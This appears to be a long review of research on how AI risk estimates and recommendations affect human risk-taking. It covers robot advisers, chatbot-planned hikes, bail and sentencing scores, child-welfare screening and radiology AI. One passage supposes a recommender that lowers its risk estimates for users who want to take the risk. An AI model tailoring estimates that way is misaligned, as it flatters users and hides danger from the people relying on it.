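Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the prospect of further information. In 2007, American analysts were almost certain that a reactor at al-Kibar, in Syria, was part of a weapons programme. But the director of the CIA told President Bush that he could offer this judgement only "with low confidence", because analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, and analysts could keep watching it, so waiting carried little risk.

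Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more information, but by the spring analysts had no practical way to get it, and waiting gave whoever was inside more time to leave. Obama approved the raid although the analysts were less certain than they had been about al-Kibar. The two operations differed in many other ways, but they illustrate how a less certain judgement can justify acting sooner.

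Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel in response to a terrorist threat. The researchers randomly varied the probability in each case by 15 percentage points. In the rescue, for example, the chance that the hostages were in the building was either 60% or 75%. The researchers also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how far the analysts disagreed and whether further investigation could change their assessment.

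Support for action rose significantly when the probability was higher, when there was less disagreement, and when the assessment was less likely to change. The effect of more reliable evidence was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People therefore responded to stated confidence as well as to the probability. Someone who cares only about the average result has good reason to wait if new information may arrive, but the amount of evidence and disagreement should matter to them only if it changes the probability or the chance of learning more.

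The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that decision-makers should gather more information before choosing.

| | Further investigation could change the assessment | Further investigation would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Support for waiting dropped clearly only when analysts largely agreed and expected to learn little more. When analysts disagreed, participants still wanted to wait, even if they had read that more investigation was unlikely to help. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, and it could be if participants thought the disagreement meant there was still something to discover. Otherwise, participants were asking for information that would not change the decision.

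In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on the three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences varied consistently from question to question. A single "low confidence" label would have hidden these differences.

All of this evidence concerns human analysts, and people may react differently when an AI system reports low confidence. Human analysts' probability estimates can also be unreliable. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that officials were overconfident about current facts and future events.

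An AI system could make an uncertain estimate more useful by stating what would change it. Suppose it tells a team that the risk of going in is 5%, but would be 20% if the basement is flooded and 2% if it isn't. These figures imply a one in six chance of flooding. Without checking, the team would go in unprotected and lose 2.5 units on average. Checking the basement first would reduce the average loss to about 1.7 units, so the check is worth up to 0.8 units.

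## How AI estimates change willingness to take on risky tasks

An accurate estimate should sometimes lead a team to take more risk, for example by going in unprotected at sites with a 2% risk instead of using protection everywhere. Taking more risk is therefore not a mistake in itself, and the reason for it matters.

An AI estimate can make people more willing to accept a risky task in at least three ways:

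- It can lower the risk they perceive. This improves their decisions if the estimate is accurate and harms them if it is too low.
- It can make them feel less responsible for the result. If a team counts only 60% of a 50-unit loss against itself, because the rest seems to be the system's fault, the loss feels like 30 units. Its threshold for using protection then rises from 10% to 5/30, or about 17%, even if it reads the estimate correctly.
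- It can justify a choice they already prefer. A team that wants to go in might ask several systems and act on the lowest answer. If each system has a 30% chance of wrongly stating a risk below 10%, and their errors are independent, asking three gives a 66% chance of at least one convenient answer.

An experiment that records only what people choose cannot tell these causes apart.

### Searching buildings with a robot's advice

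Researchers at the University of Michigan built a video game that closely resembles the team's problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments with the game, one with 30 students and one with 24. In each mission, the player takes a soldier through 40 buildings that may hide gunmen. A drone scans each building and reports the chance of a threat. A recommender program then advises the player to go in at once or to wait about 15 seconds for an armoured robot, and the player decides. The soldier loses 5 points of health when meeting a gunman without the robot, and none with it.

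Players had to finish quickly and keep the soldier healthy, but they could decide how to weigh the two goals. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the second experiment each mission had a limit of 25 minutes, and 23 of the 40 buildings contained threats. Waiting once uses 1% of the time. If the soldier starts with 100 points, an encounter with a threat takes away 5% of the soldier's health. Someone who values a percentage point of health and of time equally should therefore wait whenever the risk is above 20%. Someone who values health three times as much as time should wait whenever it is above 1/15, or about 7%.

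The recommender made the same trade-off with weights of its own. Each player completed one mission with each of three versions:

- a fixed version, which treated its own weights as the player's too
- a predicting version, which estimated the player's weights and used them to predict the player's behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own
- an adapting version, which gave advice based on the player's estimated weights.

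To estimate the weights, the program needs a model of how players respond to advice. It puts the chance that a player follows a recommendation at

t + (1 − t)q,

where t is the player's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would choose the same action on their own judgement. If t is 0.65 and q is 0.2, the chance is 72%. When a player rejects advice to go in unprotected, the program moves its estimate towards weights that favour health, because these make the rejection more likely.

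In the first experiment, the program started from weights typical of earlier players, who tended to favour health over time. In the second, it started with all weights equally likely. The researchers measured performance as the average of the health and time remaining, weighted by the preferences each player had stated before the mission.

| Experiment | Recommender | Advice followed, out of 40 | Average trust | Performance |
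|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (typical weights) | Fixed | 36.0 | 0.73 | 61.5 |
| | Predicting | 35.3 | 0.71 | 60.3 |
| | Adapting | 36.0 | 0.72 | 55.8 |
| Second (all weights equally likely) | Fixed | 28.2 | 0.42 | 45.9 |
| | Predicting | 28.7 | 0.45 | 49.1 |
| | Adapting | 35.6 | 0.65 | 51.6 |

Players followed about nine in ten recommendations when the recommender's priorities were close to theirs, and about seven in ten when they were not. In the second experiment, they also trusted the adapting version more and found the task less demanding with it. Performance did not differ significantly between versions in either experiment.

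Neither paper reports how often players went in unprotected, so following the advice more often does not show that they took more risk. Bhat and colleagues think players made much the same choices with all three versions, because the drone's report usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. If so, players agreed more with the adapting version because it recommended what they would have done anyway. Players tended to favour health, so most of the advice they rejected from the other versions was probably to go in unprotected.

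This is some evidence that people don't readily accept extra danger when a robot recommends it. The evidence is limited because nobody could get hurt and more than half of the buildings contained a threat. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern of agreement among 12 engineering students.

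Bhat and colleagues also simulated missions with computer-generated players. Mismatched weights reduced trust in the recommender only slightly when 30% of buildings contained threats, but much more when 70% did. Trust could also be low when the player and the recommender had matching weights, if both were extremely cautious, because the simulated players judged each recommendation by what they found inside. When a building has a 20% risk, advice to wait looks unnecessary four times in five, even to someone whose threshold is 7%. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show that real players would react the same way.

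### Better bets without more risk-taking

In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues (2022) found that AI advice improved people's performance on a betting task but had little effect on how much risk they took. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. One group had advice from a highly reliable AI, another had advice from a less reliable one, and a control group had none.

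The study used two measures from signal detection theory. If h is the share of winning games on which a person bets, and f is the share of losing games on which they bet, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f), and c = −[z(h) + z(f)]/2,

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first measure, d′, is higher when people are better at telling winning games from losing ones. The second, c, is lower when they are more willing to bet at all.

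Suppose someone bets on 80% of winning games and 60% of losing ones. Their d′ is 0.59 and their c is −0.55. With good advice, they might bet on 87% of winning games and 48% of losing ones, which doubles their d′ to 1.18 and leaves c almost unchanged at −0.54. If half the games are wins, they now bet on 67.5% of games instead of 70%, but they choose their bets much better.

Elder and colleagues found this kind of improvement with the highly reliable AI, as d′ rose and c did not change. People more often followed its advice to pass, but not its advice to bet. The payoffs rewarded betting, so people may already have been willing to bet and had more to learn about when to pass.

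By the same reasoning, a team that usually goes in unprotected would gain most from warnings, and a team that always uses protection would gain most from reliable all-clears. Participants still underweighted the advice. They were also risking money, and people may respond differently when they could be injured.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Declining to answer a question is a little like refusing a risky task, since it avoids the loss from a mistake but gives up the possible gain. In the 2026 preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly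 always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, participants' answers had no consequences. In each of the other three, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives shares of all questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
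|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder of the payments at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
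| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI advice sharply reduced "I don't know" answers in every experiment. The share of correct answers also fell, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right.

At these rates, when money was at stake, people lost an average of 0.5 to 1.3 cents per question without the AI and 6.0 to 6.5 cents with it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

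Putting money at stake made people somewhat more careful. When they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 when no money was at stake. People with money at stake also gave more correct answers, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI. The stakes were small, though the 60 cents people could gain or lose was more than their basic pay of 30 pence.

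Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence data also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold but became more confident because they believed the AI. When gains and losses are equal, a person should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence where money was at stake was 38 out of 100 without the AI and 74 with it.

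That belief was understandable. Participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions this AI gets wrong, and when Marcoccia and colleagues tried several newer models, the models often answered all but one of the questions correctly. The experiments therefore show clearly that wrong advice can lead people to make a confident mistake when they would otherwise have sensibly refused, but they are weaker evidence that people would take a risk they recognised as too high.

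Nobody in these experiments faced physical danger, and a team might be more careful when a wrong answer could injure someone. Marcoccia and colleagues note that larger stakes remain untested. They also did not test advice that is usually right. Such advice would make answering more reasonable but could leave people unprepared for the occasional error.

### Feeling less responsible for the outcome

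People may also take more risk with an AI's help because they feel less responsible for a bad result. When people in a group share blame, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility, and some use it to explain why groups can make riskier decisions than individuals. In a 2019 experiment by Beretta and colleagues, cited in Seabra's *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk* (2024), people who followed a wrong suggestion felt less responsible if it came from an intelligent machine than from a person.

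Seabra's own experiment, for a master's thesis, tested whether this leads to riskier choices. 138 participants played a card game online, some with help from a chatbot. Players choose how many cards to turn over, knowing that one card hides a bomb. Each card adds to their winnings, but if they turn over the bomb they lose everything. With 100 cards, for example, someone who turns over k of them keeps k units with probability 1 − k/100, so the average winnings are k(100 − k)/100. The average is highest at 50 cards, and anyone who chooses fewer gives up some of it for safety.

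Participants played two rounds. Those without the chatbot became more cautious after losing the first round, while those with it did not. The effect was marginally stronger among people who trusted AI more, and among people who tended to think outside forces control what happens to them. Seabra takes this as a sign that they shared responsibility with the chatbot.

The chatbot may instead have helped people understand the game. The bomb's position is random, so losing one round is normally no reason to be more cautious in the next. With the chatbot, 28% of players made the choices that maximize average winnings, compared with 6% without it. The experiment measured people's general beliefs about control, which only indirectly indicate how responsible they felt for a particular loss. The evidence that feeling less responsible made them accept more risk is therefore weak. A card game also lacks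 the legal and career consequences that professionals face.

*Trust the Machine or Trust Yourself* (2025) proposes that AI use makes employees more willing to accept job-related risks by improving their access to information and their predictions. Employees might take more risks simply because they think they are better informed and so perceive less risk, without any loss of responsibility.

### Robots in emergencies and flood warnings

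In 2016, Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. The robot guided people to a room in an office building, and the researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot's directions to an exit, although half had just seen it guide them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

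The robot gave no probability, so the experiment did not test how people weigh a stated risk. Some participants may have assumed that a robot in an office building knew about a better exit, or suspected that the fire was staged. The result still suggests that people can disregard evidence of a system's errors when they have to act quickly.

Flood warnings, by contrast, are meant to make people protect themselves. Google's *Tracking our progress on flood forecasting*, an older account of its AI-based system, reports that about 80% of its high-risk warnings in one monsoon season were correct. At that rate, a household should act on a warning if protecting itself costs less than 80% of the loss it would prevent. But the figure doesn't measure how many floods arrived without a warning, so a household can't use it to judge how safe it is when it has received no warning.

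People can act on an accurate warning only if it reaches them in time. Yale University's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* describes a man in the Indian state of Bihar who received no warning before a flood in 2022. He said that he and others learn from the river itself when a flood is coming.

A trial in the same state is designed to measure whether warnings change what people do. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design in *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. The trial covers 319 panchayats, local governments of two to five villages each. When Google's system predicts a flood, it sends alerts to Android phones in the area, and in some randomly chosen panchayats community volunteers also warn households. The researchers plan to compare preparedness, income, disease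 and deaths. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, Jagnani and Pande (2025) aim to find out how to deliver forecasts so that people take protective steps that are expensive but worth the cost.

People with Android phones can get the alerts anyway, so the trial may reveal more about the value of a local volunteer than about the forecast. The comparison is still much better than a survey of people who received warnings. Tech Wire Asia's *How Google AI is predicting flooding in India, Bangladesh* reports Google's finding that 65% of people warned before a flood begins can evacuate or take other precautions. Without a similar group who received no warning, that figure can't show how many would have acted anyway when they saw the water rise.

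### Rescues after AI advice

Several recent rescues involved people who had relied on AI to plan a trip. In August 2026, three novice hikers became stranded on Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot peak in California, after camping at about 8,400 feet and setting off for the summit at around 3 a.m. with daypacks. KTVU's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) attributes its account to the local authorities. According to the OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), the hikers used Google's Gemini, which underestimated the supplies they needed, and one hiker was injured.

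In the Polish Tatra Mountains, two Lithuanian tourists followed an AI's route advice into dangerous climbing terrain and needed a helicopter rescue, according to the OECD's *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains* (2026). In 2025, two hikers got stranded in snow on Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver, after following a route planned with ChatGPT, according to the OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (2025). They were wearing flat-soled sneakers, and rescuers had to bring them boots, according to Landymore's *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*. In October 2025, the tide caught two walkers at Sully Island in Wales. They said ChatGPT had given them the wrong tide times, according to Upworthy.

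The evidence on what the AI contributed varies in quality. The OECD entries come from an AI incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, so they are useful leads but not proof. The Welsh case rests on the walkers' own account, and people may prefer to blame a chatbot for their own carelessness.

Even well-documented rescues cannot show that AI makes hiking more dangerous, because inexperienced hikers got into trouble before chatbots existed, and people who use a chatbot and return safely don't make the news. A better test would compare rescue rates for hikers who planned with AI and hikers who planned without it, where both groups had similar experience and planned similar trips.

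None of these accounts includes a stated probability of harm. The hikers and walkers had asked for things like a route or a tide time, and may never have considered how likely the answer was to be wrong. Checking can be worthwhile even if an AI is usually right. If one tide time in 100 is wrong, checking a time in an official table is worth the effort whenever being caught by the tide would be more than 100 times as bad as having to check.

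### Advice that suits a choice already made

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a climb has often already decided to climb, and may use its answer mainly to justify that decision. The rescue reports don't show whether this happened. In the second Michigan experiment, players trusted a recommender more when it adapted to their priorities. They may have liked having their choices endorsed, but the advice also suited their goals better, so the result isn't clear evidence that they wanted to justify their choices.

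The adapting recommender changed how it weighed health against time, which is a matter of preference, but left the drone's estimate of the threat unchanged. A system that also lowered its risk estimates for users who wanted to go in would make it harder for them to discover they were wrong. Bhat and colleagues caution against matching a user's priorities completely, because doing so may be worse for the team, especially if the user is extremely averse to risk.

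An experiment could distinguish the wish to justify a choice from an ordinary change in how much risk people accept. Researchers could offer half the participants a bonus for finishing early, show everyone the same estimates and ask how likely they think the hazard is. Participants offered the bonus should go in unprotected more often, but the bonus gives them no reason to think the hazard is less likely. If they also report a lower risk than the others, they are probably interpreting the estimates to suit the choice they prefer.

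## What judges, doctors and caseworkers do with risk scores

Most participants in the experiments described so far lost no more than a few cents when they were wrong. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may have to defend the decision publicly, and a doctor who misses a blood clot may face a lawsuit. Studies of real decisions can show how professionals use risk scores under this pressure, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because researchers can't choose what the professionals see and often never learn what would have happened after a different decision.

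### Judges who override a bail score

In the United States, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 such cases, decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime.

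Judges see a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each type of misconduct. An algorithm calculates them from factors such as age, previous arrests and pending charges. It recommends detention for defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

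A judge can override the algorithm for two reasons. The judge may accept its ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer of them, which is a difference in threshold. Or the judge may disagree about which defendants are the risky ones. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

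effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Both rates cover released defendants only. A positive difference means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The algorithm's rate is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Leaving these people out would make the algorithm look better than it is if judges tend to detain the riskier people among those with low scores.

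Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using how the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, so all judges see similar defendants, but some release more than others. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cutoff, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff. If a judge whose overall release rate matches the algorithm's has a misconduct rate of 18%, the judge's discretion has added 2 percentage points.

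The researchers repeated this for many cutoffs, to match the release rates of different judges. The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction, but the line only has to be extended a short way, because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants. Other ways of extending it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, would have misbehaved.

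Based on the random assignment, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release against the algorithm's advice and whom to detain.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar experience and politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the officer who prepared the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had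 been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably pick out the good ones and let only them override the algorithm. The judges also had little chance to learn information the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who question defendants at length might make better overrides.

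*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, seems more favourable to human discretion. It looked at 8,352 people whose risk scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer parolees were arrested again within three years. Choosing lighter supervision had no significant effect. However, stricter supervision may reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so the result doesn't show that officers were better than the algorithm at identifying risky people.

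### Recommendations and blame

A risk tool can give a prediction, a recommendation or both. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effects of the two by studying a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but risk was still calculated the same way.

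Albright compared the change in decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 50%, and by about 40% for moderate-risk defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. She compared decisions on either side of it before and after the policy, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she attributes a rise of 30–40% in marginal cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors,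 whom judges could easily have identified as low-risk without an algorithm.

Albright argues that judges' incentives changed, since the predictions had not. If a judge follows a recommendation to be lenient and the defendant commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation takes part of the blame. Her results fit this explanation, but she did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have inferred from the recommendation how much risk the state was willing to accept.

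*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. Let c be the loss from unnecessary caution and k the loss from a risk that turns out badly. Without a recommendation, the decision threshold is c/(c + k). For the site team, c is 5 and k is 45, so the threshold is the usual 10%.

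The model adds a personal cost for people who go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. If this extra cost is d after advice to be cautious and e after advice to take the risk, the thresholds become

c/(c + k + d) after advice to be cautious, and (c + e)/(c + k + e) after advice to take the risk.

Suppose d is 50, because the team would be in serious trouble if it ignored a warning and then ran into the hazard, and e is 5, because the team's manager dislikes needless spending.

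| System's advice | Team's threshold | Choice at an 8% risk | Choice at a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Go in unprotected | Protect |
| Protect | 5% | Protect | Protect |
| Go in unprotected | 18% | Go in unprotected | Go in unprotected |

The risks in the table are the team's estimates after counting the advice as evidence, so the penalties alone explain the differences. Protecting at an 8% risk wastes 1 unit on average, and going in unprotected at a 15% risk wastes 2.5 units.

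McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can reduce this waste by giving a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to ignore it. The designer can also withhold advice when the algorithm is unsure, which leaves people free to use their own information. The same reasoning applies to a plain risk score if people read a high score as an instruction. But withholding a score also deprives people of information, so the benefit depends on how strongly they feel bound by the score.

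The model assumes that people would choose the right threshold without a recommendation. Judges may start out too cautious, because releasing someone who reoffends brings more criticism than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. In that case, a lenient recommendation that protects them from blame could bring their threshold closer to the right one.

Judicial elections provide some evidence that blame affects how judges use algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct changed little, so the extra public attention did not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

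### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders across the state in 2002, to keep the 25% with the lowest risk out of prison or jail. For these offenders, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff, who got this recommendation, with those just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still followed only 44% of the recommendations.

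The score produced no net change in imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders who were eligible for a score with other offenders, before and after its introduction. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

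There was no robust evidence of the fall in crime that should have followed from locking up riskier people in place of less risky ones. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gains in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

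Judges departed from the recommendations partly because they cared about more than risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous adult imprisonments. But judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After the score was introduced, the probability of imprisonment for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Simulations suggest that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

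These overrides may have been deliberate choices rather than errors. That possibility is less of a concern in the bail study, because the law there allows judges to consider only misconduct before trial, and the results were similar across age groups and types of misconduct. At sentencing, the law allows judges to pursue several goals, and an algorithm that predicts only reoffending cannot be used to tell whether they balanced those goals badly. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of its variation.

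Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges political cover, since they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. Several judges suggested this in interviews. This explanation would also fit Albright's results, but sex offenders made up only 3% of all cases, too few for a closer analysis.

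### What call workers could see

Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely it predicts a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker can skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

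For some time, a fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off.

The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but afterwards their choices were more closely related to the correct score. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.

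The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. As with bail, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases workers turned away.

The workers had information from the call itself, which the tool never used. The fault mostly replaced real entries in the tool's data, such as a family's past contact with child services, with zeros, but workers could still look up the originals. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and newer staff might not check the records as carefully.

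Workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. Anyone who gives some weight to the call and the records will investigate more often when the score leaves out something serious. This is still a useful safeguard, but only against errors that people can see in other information. If the county's records had been wrong too, or if the tool had given the wrong weight to a correct record, workers would have had less evidence of the error. They were also worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the highest group.

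The workers' success is consistent with the bail judges' failure because the two groups faced different tasks. The workers had to do better than a faulty score and could use full records and a telephone call, while the judges had to do better than a working score with little more than the report that contained it.

### Radiologists and lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, and the eight sites in the study began using the AI between 2019 and 2022. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area, but it gives no probability.

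Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but the gap could appear even if the AI had no influence on them. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot. A radiologist and an AI work separately, and each finds 95% of the clots and wrongly reports a clot in 1.5% of the other scans. They will agree on 98% of the scans the AI clears and 83% of those it flags, because most scans contain no clot.

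Radiologists rejected 30% of flagged clots in the first year of using the AI but only 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from later events that the flags were usually right, or stopped checking them as carefully. Fear of a lawsuit could also have lowered the rate, since a missed clot is harder to defend if the AI had flagged it. The team of radiologists and the software's interface also changed over the period.

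To tell whether radiologists are learning or deferring, researchers need to know which flags were right, including those the radiologists rejected. Suppose 88 of every 100 flagged scans show a clot.

| | Real clots rejected | False flags rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second year, if they only deferred more | 7 | 5 | 12 |

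The overall rejection rate is the same in both versions of the second year. If radiologists simply deferred to the AI, they would still make fewer errors than in the first year (14 instead of 18), because the AI is usually right. But seven patients would now get a diagnosis of a clot they don't have. A panel of specialists could tell the two versions apart by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report.

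For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of AI alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. If the hospital kept their drafts from before and after each alert, researchers could see how often the AI changed a diagnosis.

The evidence so far is ambiguous. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the AI's flags to inspect them accepted 91% of flags. Those who inspected the fewest and those who inspected the most both accepted about 81%, perhaps because the first group ignored the AI and the second found its mistakes. Among the radiologists who rejected the most flags each year, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and then became more independent. But the group contains different people each year, and some radiologists read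 so few scans that one or two rejections could put them in it.

When a radiologist had rejected an AI flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the repeat scan 31% of the time, and neither did 65% of the time. These scans don't settle the question either, because only a few dozen patients had one and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

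Death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI's introduction, and radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans in both periods. Other things also changed over these years, so the AI may still have had an effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the AI's effects on diagnosis and health.

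### What field and laboratory studies can each show

Judges follow an algorithm more closely before an election, and radiologists reject far fewer flags after a year of daily use. A laboratory study could hardly have found either pattern. Laboratory studies also usually set the goal in advance, for example by paying people for correct answers. In such an experiment, a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high risk score would appear to be making an error, even though the leniency may be intentional.

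Laboratory researchers, however, can choose cases where they know the right answer, whatever the participant decides. They can also show people wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical with real children or patients. The Allegheny study was possible only because a fault occurred and the county was open about it. Laboratory researchers can also ask people for a probability before and after they see the AI's estimate, as the chest X-ray experiment did. This helps to separate beliefs about a risk from thresholds.

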